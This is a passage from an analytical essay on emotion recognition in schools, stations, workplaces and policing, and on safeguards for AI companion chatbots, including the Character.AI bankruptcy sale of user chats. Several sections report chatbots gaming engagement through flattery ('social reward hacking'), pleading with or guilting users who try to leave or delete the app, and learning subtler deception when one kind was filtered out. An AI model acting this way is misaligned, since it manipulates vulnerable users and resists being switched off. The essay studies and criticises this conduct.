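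An accuracy figure for interrogation software, such as Miaodong's 80%, also depends on who decided which suspects were lying. Xinktech worked with police officers to label more than 2,000 hours of video, so a high score for its software may only mean that it reproduces the officers' suspicions.

Some emotion recognition systems probably were in use. The Taipei Times (2021), carrying a Guardian report, said that police in China and security services in Thailand and some African countries used a Taigusys system. Axios' *China touts dubious emotion recognition tech* (2019) relayed Chinese claims that the technology had been rolled out in stations, airports and Xinjiang, where the authorities were holding Uighur Muslims in mass detention. But it also quoted Zhen Wenzhuang, who said that only a few schools and police bureaus had such products. All of this evidence is at least five years old, so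 it is a poor guide to how common the practice is now.

Chinese police researchers and vendors often cited foreign programmes, including SPOT and iBorderCtrl, as proof that emotion recognition works. SPOT trained officers at US airports to spot suspicious expressions by eye. ARTICLE 19 points out that American auditors and a former SPOT manager had exposed the scheme's weak scientific basis, and that officers had described colleagues stopping Black and Hispanic travellers because of how they looked. A public body that hears about a success abroad should check how the programme ended.

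### Cameras in Chinese classrooms

The best-documented school case is Hangzhou No. 11 Middle School, which in May 2018 began testing a system it had developed with the camera maker Hikvision. According to ARTICLE 19, the cameras scanned pupils' faces every 30 seconds for seven emotional states, including neutral, and also logged six behaviours, such as reading and raising a hand. The system graded pupils A, B or C. Twenty minutes into a lesson, the teacher's screen displayed for three minutes the names of pupils who were not paying attention. Screens in the corridors showed how many pupils were making "sour faces".

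The school said it had used the system on only two classes and counted only resting one's head on the desk as negative behaviour. Some pupils were still frightened, and one said they no longer dared to be absent-minded in class. Others found that the system recorded them as concentrating if they stared straight ahead. Some noticed attentive classmates getting a C, and the cameras often failed to recognise pupils who had changed their hairstyle or put on glasses. Media accounts differ on whether the school later removed the system or only scaled it back.

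A rival product from Hanwang Education photographed whole classes once a second and sent parents and teachers a weekly score for each child. At least seven schools had it by the end of 2017. Sixth Tone reported that one of them, Niulanshan First Secondary School in Beijing, never told its 3,300 pupils that the cameras were analysing them. At another school, pupils unplugged the cameras the day before their final exams. Caixin Global's *Pilot Programs Are Spying on Kids in the Classroom* (2019) reported that a hashtag meaning "thank God I graduated already" had drawn more than 23 million views.

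Chinese academics disagreed about what to do. Many worried that pupils would develop "performative personalities", feigning interest because they were rewarded for showing it on camera. Xiong Bingqi of Shanghai Jiaotong University wanted schools to remove the cameras. He Shanyun, an education researcher at Zhejiang University, thought that pupils would act less if schools used the data only to follow their learning, not to reward or punish them. He Shanyun's proposal is sensible, but it relies on pupils believing that schools will use the data only in this way. One boy at Niulanshan already feared that universities would see when he had been inattentive.

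Official interest continued despite the public criticism. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* reports that pilot schools now monitor facial expressions during lessons and screen pupils for psychological problems, and that the education ministry wants other schools to follow. In April 2026 the ministry and four other government bodies published an *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026). According to its English translators, the uses it promotes include more effective classroom surveillance of teachers and pupils. The plan doesn't show that more schools have adopted such systems, but it makes wider use more likely.

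### British railway stations

In 2022 Network Rail, the state-owned company that runs Britain's railway infrastructure, began a trial of AI cameras at major stations. Its main aims were to detect trespassing, overcrowding, bicycle theft and slippery floors. Documents that the campaign group Big Brother Watch obtained under freedom of information law also described software that could classify passengers as happy, sad or angry. Network Rail wrote that this could "measure satisfaction" and "maximise advertising and retail revenue".

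Big Brother Watch's *UK train stations trialled Amazon emotion detection that could feed you adverts* (2024) says that the trials covered eight stations and that some of them analysed passengers' emotions. According to TechSpot, cameras took a picture when someone crossed a "virtual tripwire" at the ticket barriers and sent it to Rekognition, Amazon's image analysis service.

A Network Rail spokesperson said that no analysis of emotions took place, though the AI camera system did record passengers' age range and gender until that part of the programme ended (Lancefield, 2024, *Network Rail denies using AI cameras to detect passengers' emotions*). The consultancy that ran the tests also said it had ruled out emotion detection, according to Xataka On's *Officials Used AI Cameras to 'Read' Emotions on UK Subways*.

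The documents show that the system could analyse emotions and that somebody had a commercial use in mind, but not whether it actually analysed them. Logs of the requests sent to Amazon and the results it returned would be much better evidence than either side's statement. Whether or not the system analysed emotions, passengers had no chance to object because they did not know about the trial. The trial is also a clear example of a safety project acquiring a second purpose, since detecting slippery floors does not require judging which passengers are in the mood to buy something.

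### Offices and call centres

Evidence about employers is patchy, partly because outsiders rarely see the software. The Irish Times' *Workplace mood-monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (2026) found from patent records that Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Meta were among the companies interested in collecting data on workers' feelings. A patent shows that a company wanted to protect an idea, but the company may never build the product. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes tools closer to ordinary use, which record workers' expressions and movements by webcam to judge whether they are paying enough attention.

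Budapest Bank used software to analyse recordings of customer-service calls, infer callers' emotions and decide which dissatisfied customers to ring back. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority fined the bank 250 million forints, about €650,000 at the time, partly because it had not properly told callers about the analysis. One of the bank's aims was to stop customers from leaving, so a company may have the same motive for reading emotions in a complaints call as when a user says goodbye to a chatbot.

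Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik describe a voice-based lie detector that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, tested over three years. The department spent £2.4 million before concluding that it was not useful. Independent linguists had found no scientific evidence for the manufacturer's claims. The department was right to stop, but a small test on recordings with known answers could have given it an earlier warning.

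A California law completed on 30 September 2026 bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict an employee's emotional state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026). It covers public employers, including school districts, but protects their staff, not their pupils. Actu Alt Plus' *IA et émotions au travail* (2026) reports that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with a penalty of up to $500 for each violation. An earlier draft would have let employees sue, but the digest of the final version mentions enforcement only by the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors. The law's effect will therefore depend largely on whether they bring cases.

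### Tracking and steering the public mood

Governments can also try to measure how a whole population feels. They usually collect public posts, use software to label each one as angry, anxious or content, and count the labels by place and day. This is part of digital social governance, in which public bodies and other institutions use digital systems to monitor, sort or steer people.

Counting emotion labels can be useful even when many are wrong, because random errors partly cancel out in a large total. A sudden rise in angry posts about tap water in one district is a good reason to test the water. But a large total does not correct for the differences between people who post and people who don't, or for people becoming afraid to post. If a city normally sees 1,000 angry posts a day and the number falls to 400 after police question some of the writers, a mood index based on that count will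 improve, although residents may be angrier than before.

The Chinese sociologists He and Qi argue in *The Cultivation, Performance and Governance of Emotions in Digital Era* (2025) that platforms can intensify, distort and polarise feelings, because people post anonymously, news spreads fast and algorithms choose what circulates. They see this as a challenge to social harmony and to the state's "emotional governance". The experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues supports part of their argument, since changing the ranking of posts changed how angry people felt. The result also means that anyone who controls a ranking has some power to calm or provoke people.

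Authorities can influence how people feel by adding their own posts to social media, even if they don't control how posts are ranked. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) examined leaked emails from the internet propaganda office of one Chinese district. The government posts in these emails seldom argued with critics. Most praised the country or the Communist Party, and they came in bursts, often when the authorities might have feared unrest. The researchers estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million posts a year. That total is uncertain because it extrapolates from one district, but the content and timing of the posts are good evidence that the authorities were trying to shift public attention and mood.

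Mood tracking makes such a campaign easier to time and to evaluate. It also lets officials choose between fixing the cause of public anger and removing the signs of it. An assessor can judge whether the system served residents or controlled them by checking whether most past alerts led to repairs or to deleted posts and police visits.

### The case for better services and earlier help

Supporters of emotion recognition have serious arguments. In the literature that Katirai reviewed, they propose using it to spot signs of workplace harassment, keep lorry drivers safe and help autistic children practise recognising feelings. Teachers of online courses cannot see their students' faces, and many students drop out, so a warning that a class is confused could help. In the Chinese study *Intelligent Assessment of Classroom Learning Engagement*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed behaviour and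 emotion together to follow one class through a recorded lesson. They reported that their models were accurate and argued that such tracking can improve teaching.

ChinaTalk reports that China's government also hopes AI tools will narrow the large gap between rich and poor schools. Software might alert a village school with no counsellor that a child is in distress. This is the best argument for the technology, and it would be callous to dismiss it because the same cameras can be oppressive.

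But an alert only helps if somebody competent responds, and buying the software doesn't give a school a counsellor. For a school that can afford either one, a counsellor is the better choice because they can both notice distress and do something about it.

Some of the examples are also weaker than they first appear. The founder of Meezao, which sells classroom software, said that abuse at a Beijing kindergarten had shown him how emotion recognition could protect children. In a trial at a preschool, the software identified fear on many children's faces when an athletic male stranger walked in. Even if it was right, small children are often afraid of strangers, so their fear was not evidence that the man was dangerous, and the software would miss abuse that happened where there was no camera.

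The case for using emotion recognition to help people is strongest when they have asked for the help and the helper cannot punish them. A driver may welcome an alarm that wakes them at the wheel, but has good reason to object if their employer records every yawn.

### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists this among nine banned practices, and the ban has applied since February 2025. There are exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly in its guidelines. Under the guidelines, safety means protecting life and health, so an employer cannot use the exception to prevent theft, and general monitoring of staff for stress or burnout does not count as medical use. The guidelines are not binding, and the courts may interpret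 the exceptions differently.

The main limit on the ban is the Act's definition of emotion recognition, which covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of walking. The Commission reads the ban in the same way. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's mood from their typing rhythm, which is biometric, but not software that infers it from the wording of their emails. California's law has no such limit and applies to tools that collect employees' "communications", which should include the text of messages.

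The Act also does not count every reading of a face as emotion recognition. It excludes detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue, and noting that someone is smiling without inferring how they feel.

| Use | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| A camera that infers whether pupils are bored | Prohibited |
| Voice software that infers call-centre workers' emotions | Prohibited |
| The same software applied only to callers | Lawful under the Act, with a duty to inform callers |
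| Software that infers staff morale from the text of emails | Outside the emotion ban |
| A camera that detects a bus driver's fatigue | Outside the emotion ban |
| A lie detector that reads travellers' faces at a border | High risk, but lawful under the Act |

Other laws, including data protection and employment law, still apply to the uses in every row. Budapest Bank was fined under data protection law before the AI Act existed.

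Outside work and education, an organisation that uses emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some lawful uses against crime. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that authorities also began enforcing the Act's bans more widely on that date. Being told does little to help people who cannot refuse. For example, travellers who see a sign at a border post saying that software will judge their honesty must still either answer or go home.

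The Act classes most of the remaining uses of emotion recognition as high risk, and so requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight. These requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until December 2027. A public body that buys a system before then can write the same requirements into its contract.

The ban protects workers and pupils because they depend on the institution that monitors them. Asylum seekers and benefit claimants depend on institutions at least as much, but the ban does not cover them. Lawmakers may have had reasons for this, such as leaving room for police and border agencies, but those reasons are not evidence that the technology works any better at a border than in a classroom.

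### Six questions, and a school with bored pupils

A public body considering emotion recognition should ask about purpose, scientific validity, necessity, less intrusive means, appeal and reuse, in that order. Nobody can test whether a system works before knowing what it is for, and there is no point in designing an appeals process for a system that doesn't work. For example, a secondary school might want cameras that detect bored pupils. The EU bans this use, so the questions are relevant only to schools in places without such a ban.

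A school that wants to detect boredom should first decide why. It may want to improve dull lessons, find pupils who are falling behind, or catch those who daydream. Improving lessons requires information about the class, not about named children, and finding pupils who are struggling requires information about their work. A school that mainly wants to catch daydreamers should not go ahead, because punishing children for how they look will teach them to fake attention. Schools should also write their purpose down, because the same system could be used for another. A newspaper account of the Hangzhou system suggested that it could compare teachers' popularity by counting "happy" pupils, which is a different purpose from noticing who has their head on the desk.

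To establish validity, the vendor needs to show that its boredom score matches what pupils say they felt, in ordinary lessons, at the age in question, and for children who were not in the training data. ARTICLE 19 cites research in which facial emotion software did worse on children. The vendor also needs to show that the score is related to learning. The categories used by Taigusys, one of the Chinese suppliers, are evidence that looking attentive and learning are different things. It called pupils who listen attentively but get bad grades the "falsely earnest type", and described a "top student" as possibly having "unfocused listening" and good grades.

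The number of readings matters too. A system that scans 30 pupils every 30 seconds makes 2,700 readings in a 45-minute lesson. If only 2% are wrong, that is 54 mistakes per lesson. Averaging over the lesson will remove much of the random error, but if a girl frowns whenever she concentrates, the software will misjudge her all year.

To test necessity, the school should ask what a teacher would do differently after seeing the score. Many teachers already know that the class goes quiet on Friday afternoons but lack the time to plan a better lesson. If the school still expects a benefit, it could give the scores to a random half of its teachers and compare how much the two groups' classes have learned by the end of term. TUM's *Artificial intelligence in classroom management*, a summary of a 2025 review, calls for more research on the effect on learning.

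Less intrusive methods are easy to find here. The teacher can end a lesson with a two-question quiz and an anonymous slip asking which part was boring. A colleague can sit in on the lesson. In computer-based lessons, pupils can press a button when they are lost, much as Picard's group let people report their own frustration. Pupils may lie on a slip too, but anonymity gives them less reason to. The cameras have to do better than these methods.

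An appeal against a boredom score is nearly impossible to decide, because no pupil can prove that they were interested at a given moment. The fair rule is to delete any score that a pupil disputes, and to have someone other than the class teacher handle the request. Pupils must also know that the scores exist, which those at Niulanshan did not. A school that finds the deletion rule unworkable because it would lose too many scores was planning to use them for decisions about individual children, and they are not good enough for that.

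Schools should set limits on reusing footage before they record any. Footage of children's faces would be valuable to the vendor for training other products, and one Chinese company, EmoKit, reportedly obtained 20 terabytes of interrogation video from a police department. The contract should forbid training on the footage, sharing it with universities or the police, and using it to discipline pupils. Deleting the video at the end of each lesson would protect pupils better than these contract terms, because deleted footage cannot be reused.

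On present evidence, the school should not buy the cameras. They would probably fail on validity, and teachers would learn more from the paper slips about which lessons to change. The same questions could lead a bus company to approve fatigue alarms for its drivers. Its purpose is narrow, it can check the alarm against drivers' measured alertness, and people can die if a warning is missed. The company would still have to show that shorter shifts wouldn't work better, and keep records of yawning out of drivers' personnel files.

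## Choosing safeguards and checking that they work

Ethicists and engineers have written guidance for companies that must decide what to change in chatbots millions of people already use. Much of it is sensible, but some is so general that any company would meet it.

### Three ethical frameworks

*An Ethical Framework for Guiding the Development of Affectively-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Ong, 2021) divides the duties for systems that recognise emotion between the developer, who builds the AI, and the operator, who deploys it. The division is meant to stop each from blaming the other when something goes wrong.

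| Developer: "provable beneficence" | Operator: "responsible stewardship" |
|---|---|
| Scientific validity | A purpose fixed in advance |
| As little bias as possible | Checks that real outcomes match the intended ones |
| Accuracy on people outside the training data | Privacy, consent and users' control of their data |
| Openness about training data and limitations | Trained staff and secure data |

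The duty to keep to a fixed purpose is the most useful of these. Ong imagines a bank that reads customers' emotions to improve its service and later uses the same data to predict who will repay a loan. A purpose as loose as "to better understand our customers" would permit both uses, so the bank could never breach it.

An operator may also want to use a system on people unlike those in the training data, as when a start-up builds a companion for pensioners on another company's language model. Ong holds the operator responsible for that decision, but expects it to demand proof from the developer that the system works on the new group.

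Ong deliberately leaves out AI that expresses emotion, so the framework doesn't cover a chatbot that pleads with every user without detecting their emotions. Ong also requires that the benefits to the people whose emotions the AI reads outweigh the harms to them. But Ong leaves open how to weigh the risks to these people against the operator's gain when the two conflict, which is the main question for a product that earns money from engagement.

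IEEE 7014, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE (2024) for systems that emulate empathy, has a broader scope. Its working group included the simulation of emotion as well as its recognition. In February 2026 the association approved an extension, 7014.1, which IEEE (2026) describes as applying to general-purpose AI that companies market as companions, assistants or similar partners. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the extension's 29 recommendations, which include designing "for wellbeing, not time-on-app" and never blurring the difference between performing care and feeling it.

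*Emulated Empathy and Ethics in Action* (Technology and Society, 2021), written by the IEEE 7014 team, warns that guidance too open to interpretation "may lack teeth" or serve as "ethical whitewashing". IEEE 7014 combines firm guidance with self-assessment, which still lets a company judge its own work. *Emulated Empathy* (McStay, 2025) argues for combining voluntary standards with regulation. McStay chaired the group that wrote the extension to IEEE 7014.

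Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, raise a problem with any test based on users' satisfaction. Researchers who try to align AI with human goals usually treat those goals as fixed, but in a long relationship the AI also changes what the person wants. The person's satisfaction may therefore only show that the AI has been persuasive. "Socioaffective alignment" means judging a system by how it behaves within that relationship over time.

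In reward hacking, a system raises its score in a way its designers did not want, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases so that it can clean up more mess. Kirk and colleagues call it "social reward hacking" when a chatbot uses affection or flattery to get longer conversations, more disclosures or better ratings at the expense of the user's long-term well-being. Pleading with users who want to leave also breaks an older principle of AI safety, that people should be able to shut a system down without it resisting.

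They describe three dilemmas: whether to serve users' present wishes or their long-term good, how to keep people's choices their own while an AI shapes their preferences, and how to value AI companionship without displacing human company. They concede that autonomy is hard to measure, because a free change of mind can look much like undue influence. Recording what people want before they become attached would help tell the two apart. If someone signs up to practise conversation for twenty minutes a day and six months later is talking for three hours a day, they may have chosen that freely, but the company should have to ask whether they did.

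Under all three frameworks, designers should judge a system by its effects on the user and keep checking after release. As far as their descriptions show, none of them defines how much dependence is too much or how long "long-term" is. Without those definitions, a company can tell an auditor that it designs for well-being whatever its logs contain. A usable test needs a behaviour to count, a threshold, and a consequence for crossing it.

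### Changing the objective

The most direct safeguard is to stop rewarding engagement. A company can stop using predictions of who will keep talking to calculate the reward, select training examples or decide what to launch. It can instead use measures such as whether users say weeks later that the time was well spent. If it keeps rewarding engagement but subtracts a penalty for harm, the penalty has to outweigh the reward for the extra minutes gained from the most vulnerable users.

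The evidence is better for feeds than for chatbots. When Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile posts down people's feeds on X, anger fell and time spent did not change significantly. For chatbots, the strongest argument is that later repairs work poorly. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, adding safety examples did little to stop manipulation when the reward was left unchanged.

With delayed surveys, a company used to weekly tests would have to wait a month for each answer. It might also lose revenue, though nobody outside these companies knows how much.

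To make the change testable, the company should write down before each release what result would stop the launch. For example, it might refuse to launch a version if the share of heavy users who call their time well spent falls by five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 65%, it needs about 1,400 answers for each version, which a large app can easily collect. The company fails the test if it launches a version despite such a fall, or if it has no data. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. Such a rule belongs in those tests, but a test is a safeguard only if the company would block a launch over a bad enough score.

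### Keeping emotion data out of engagement training

A companion chatbot needs the information that a user's mother has died to reply decently, but the model that predicts who will renew a subscription does not. Keeping such information out of the second model limits the damage even when the system's objective is poor, because a company that cannot single out lonely users has less to gain from pleading with them to stay.

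Deleting a "loneliness" field would achieve little, because the chatbot in those simulations learned whom to manipulate from what users wrote, without any label. *Soft Law for Unintentional Empathy* (2025) makes the related point about regulation that a system may respond to emotion incidentally and without labelling it. The company therefore has to exclude from engagement training the whole of any conversation in which a user confides something, or train only on conversations that users have knowingly donated for that purpose.

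No direct trial has tested this control, so the case for it rests on simulation and reasoning. It also has a drawback, because developers need conversations about grief to make a chatbot better at discussing grief. A separate collection of conversations from users who agreed to safety research would meet most of that need.

Testers can check the separation by planting made-up details in confiding chats, such as the death of a budgerigar called Thelonius, and then searching the engagement training files for them. If they plant 300 and find none, the leakage rate is probably below 1%. Finding even one proves that the separation has failed. The search would miss a detail that was passed on only as a score, so the testers should also have the engagement model score contrasting goodbyes, as in the reward-model test described earlier. Any score advantage it gives a plea should be the same whether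 or not the user mentions being alone.

### Ending pressure at exit

A ban on pressuring users to stay is the easiest safeguard to specify. When a user says goodbye, the chatbot should say goodbye once, without raising a new subject, claiming to be hurt or sending a reproachful notification later. The same rule should apply when someone cancels a subscription or deletes an account, since Kirk and colleagues cite research in which Replika's chatbots discouraged users from deleting the app.

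The farewell study by De Freitas and colleagues is good evidence that the ban would work and that the company would lose little, since even the most effective tactic gained only a minute or so of extra chat. Flourish's clean record suggests that the ban is also practical.

A sensible threshold is that fewer than 1% of an app's replies to goodbyes pressure the user. This is a judgement call, and it still allows many bad replies on a large platform. An app passes if coders find no pressure in 300 scripted goodbyes spread over many characters. If they find one case, the app passes only if they test about 475 goodbyes in total and find no second case.

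Companies could comply with this rule but pressure users at other times instead. When Williams and colleagues filtered one kind of deception out of their training data, the chatbot learned a subtler kind. Testers should therefore also code the last few messages before the goodbye and every notification over the next day. The ban needs one exception, for a goodbye that suggests the person may be in danger.

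### Limiting simulated need and affection

Some AI companions pressure users throughout the day, so a rule about goodbyes is not enough. Chen and Hiniker interviewed a woman whose companion constantly asked her to reassure it that she loved it. Participants described such pleas as effective and said they felt obliged to care for their companion.

*From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) gives a less obvious example, in which a chatbot called Alaric told a participant, "it hurts to see you remain stuck". The message is kind, but it also presents the user's bad week as a cause of the companion's suffering. The study found emotional dependence alongside relational harm 25 times, but this count can't show that the chatbot's expressions of care caused the dependence.

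Safeguards would do better to restrict simulated need, meaning claims that the companion will suffer or that the user is responsible for its feelings, than to remove all warmth. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, a neutral voice and a more engaging one did not lead to significantly different levels of loneliness or dependence. Cheng and colleagues found that a cooler tone did not weaken the effect of flattery. A companion restricted in this way could still say "I'm glad you told me", but not "I was so lonely while you were gone".

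Adults who want a needy character lose something under this rule, but a company can let them switch one on, provided that it is off by default and stops when the user stops role-playing. Raters who don't know which version produced each reply can then score several hundred ordinary replies for need and, separately, for warmth. The default version passes if fewer than 1% of its replies express need and its warmth scores are no lower than before. The test includes warmth because a developer could reduce expressions of need by making the companion cold to everyone.

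### Breaks and reminders

Break prompts and reminders that the system is a machine leave the product unchanged and rely on the user to resist it. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced prompts to take a break during long ChatGPT sessions. *Feeling Machines* (Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues, 2025) recommends clear and persistent disclosure that the system is a machine. People have a right to that information, but it is weak protection because users who know they are talking to software still feel guilt and believe its flattery.

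A time limit can also target frequent use when that isn't the problem. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a follow-up to Guingrich and Graziano's trial, which compared an AI companion with word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Few people would call for limits on word games, so the result suggests that frequent use is a poor measure of harm.

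A company should not pass or fail a product solely on its users' scores on an AI dependence questionnaire. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing questionnaires did not match what participants said about their own dependence.

The most promising version of a break reminder lets users set a limit in advance and choose what happens when they reach it. A company can test it by inviting users who say they want to cut down and giving the tool to a random half of them. If 30% of those without the tool meet their own goal after a month, about 350 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise to 40% among those with it. If the tool doesn't help more people meet their goals, it has failed, even if most people press "OK" when it appears. The main drawback is that a reminder can interrupt at a bad time, such as when someone has just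 described an assault.

### Referring people in crisis

A crisis safeguard has to recognise danger, respond to it and offer a route to human help. As with the distress detector described earlier, most flags will be false alarms. OpenAI estimated a 0.15% rate of suicidal planning among ChatGPT's weekly users, which would be 1,500 people in every million. A detector that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people who are in danger and about 10,000 who are not.

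Whether false alarms are acceptable depends on what the system does when it flags someone. Showing a helpline number to 10,000 people who don't need it is a small nuisance, but sending the police to their homes would be intolerable. The response should be stronger when the danger is more certain, and a trained person should review anything beyond an offer of help.

A referral can also feel like dismissal. When someone finally admits to suicidal thoughts, the chatbot may give them a telephone number and end the chat. It should give the number and, if the person wants, continue the conversation.

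Tests should also cover long conversations, because OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in them. A test that raises the subject in the opening message may therefore make the product look safer than it is. Testers should place the same disclosures early in some conversations and after 150 messages in others. Some disclosures should be explicit and others indirect, and testers should mix in harmless phrases such as "this deadline is killing me". A product that misses any explicit disclosure fails the test. For indirect disclosures, clinicians should set the acceptable miss rate before seeing the results.

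### Restricting minors' access

Of these controls, keeping minors out addresses the cause least directly, because the product stays just as manipulative for everyone else. It is still reasonable when a company cannot show that its product is safe for children. Character.AI did this in 2025, when it ended open-ended chats for users under 18, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*.

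Asking for a date of birth stops only children who answer honestly. Software that estimates age from behaviour or a photograph does better, but it misses some minors and flags some adults. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the software catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the adults, it blocks 135 people, 45 of whom are adults. To get back in, those adults may have to give identity documents to a company that already stores their private conversations.

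Some teenagers also lose something they found helpful, and others may move to a service with weaker rules. Any check on the restriction therefore needs to cover where teenagers go as well as whether they leave.

A realistic test would have 100 teenagers, with their parents' consent, try to sign up however they normally would, including by lying. They would stop before any conversation starts. The company might fail if more than five teenagers get through. An equal number of adults should also try, so that the company can't pass by blocking everybody.

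### Changing or withdrawing a companion

Safeguards can hurt the people they are meant to protect. In February 2023, Replika's maker disabled erotic role play with its companions, soon after Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. Kirk and colleagues cite reports of heartbroken users. The company restored the feature for existing customers the following month.

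An earlier study of Replika by Laestadius and colleagues, cited in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), had provided some warning. Users reported intense feelings of loss when a policy or technical change abruptly altered their relationship with the chatbot.

The same thing happens on other services. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a Reddit user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion during more than a year of isolation and stress. After an update made the companion colder and more distant, the user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and left the service. Namvarpour and colleagues quote another user who had a panic attack on waking to find the site unavailable. Like other forum posts, these accounts don't show how common such distress is.

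OpenAI had similar trouble with GPT-4o, a general assistant rather than a companion product. It removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because users protested. In February 2026 it withdrew the model from ChatGPT with about two weeks' notice, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure is a fair measure of how many people the change affected, but it doesn't show how badly they were affected, and those who had kept choosing an old model for months probably included the most attached users.

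But the users' protests were not enough reason to keep GPT-4o for ever. An update had made the model flatter people and reinforce their negative emotions, and some users may have loved it for that. A company should correct dangerous behaviour, such as confirming a delusion, immediately, but it can change the tone slowly and keep the name, the memories and the harmless mannerisms.

A gradual exit would give users several months' notice, a copy of their conversations and some choice of when to leave. Meanwhile, the company would admit no new users, and the companion would not beg anyone to stay. Character.AI did part of this in 2025, when it cut under-18s' daily chat time in steps over several weeks before ending it. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, complain that no regulatory instrument distinguishes lasting emotional bonds with AI from the use of a tool. Regulation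 therefore doesn't require a company that retires a companion to consider its users any more than if it were retiring a spreadsheet program.

The belief that a gradual exit is kinder rests mostly on common sense. A gradual exit also prolongs exposure to a harmful product, and some people may find it worse than stopping at once. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues offers some reassurance about stopping, but its volunteers knew they could have their AI back.

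A company could test at little cost whether losing an AI companion causes serious distress by withdrawing the product from users in random order over several weeks. It would survey consenting users and compare those who had already lost their companion with those who still had it. If serious distress rose by more than a margin set in advance, the company would pause the withdrawal and offer more help before continuing.

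### Who keeps the chats when a company fails

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It then had to sell its assets, the most sensitive of which was what users had told its chatbots.

The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, told the court that customers typically spent two hours a day on Character.AI. Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* that the chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space" to users who asked about privacy. The Trustee called the written privacy policy "ambiguous" and said it seemed to allow the sale of at least some chats.

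According to a press release from California's attorney general, relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), the assets included conversations, each linked to a user's profile, and risk scores for users the company had flagged. A crisis safeguard may need such scores, but someone seeking to exploit users could use them to find vulnerable people.

State attorneys general intervened within two days of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. In a notice to the court, described in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they insisted that any sale address child safety, age checks and privacy. Later in October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard contract for bidders included none of them.

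The opening bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was formed one day before the company chose it. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the bidder's $10 million contract depended on a court order moving the chats without asking users again, and that the company's privacy promises would end when the sale closed. The judge allowed the opening bid on condition that the company name the bidder's backer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, identifies the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

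By then 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, they said that the sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, including 2.1 million registered to minors, and that the company had promised never to sell users' data. They wanted any buyer to be bound by the original privacy commitments.

The court moved some way towards them. On 30 October, the judge had only encouraged the company to consider a privacy ombudsman, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). A month later, North Carolina's attorney general announced that the court had ordered one, an independent expert who would advise the court on any sale of user data (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale*, 2026).

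The auction took place on 1 December, and the company announced the result the next day. Press reports gave several prices, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) helps to reconcile them.

| Reported price | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Smirks and Pangs' opening offer in November |
| $24.7 million | The cash in its winning bid |
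| Over $32 million | The same winning bid, including non-cash items |
| $20 million | Disney's separate licence to some technology, without the app or the chats |

On 6 December the court had approved neither deal. Faisal (2026) wrote that day in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* that a hearing on 7 and 8 December would decide whether they went ahead.

Character.ai denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), it says that chats will move with the platform so people can keep their accounts and characters, and that no under-18 accounts or associated data will go to the buyer. Continuity has value to users, as the experience of Replika's customers shows. But the buyer's "commitment" to high privacy standards, described in the announcement, protects users only if the court order or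 the contract makes it binding.

The exclusion of minors has a gap too. The company can exclude only the accounts it knows belong to children, so the transferred data may include a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19. It is also unclear from the announcement whether anyone will delete the excluded minors' chats.

Users had no good way to protect themselves once the company was insolvent, because its duty by then was to raise money for creditors. An assessor should therefore ask a company, while it is still solvent, what a buyer would receive if it failed. The company should be able to list every kind of emotion data it holds, including risk scores, with a reason and a deletion date for each. To test deletion, the assessor can open ten accounts, confide in the chatbot and ask for the data to be deleted. After the promised period, the assessor can have someone search the live systems, backups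 and training files for remaining data, which a future buyer could own.

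## Checking a product against laws on manipulation and emotional dependence

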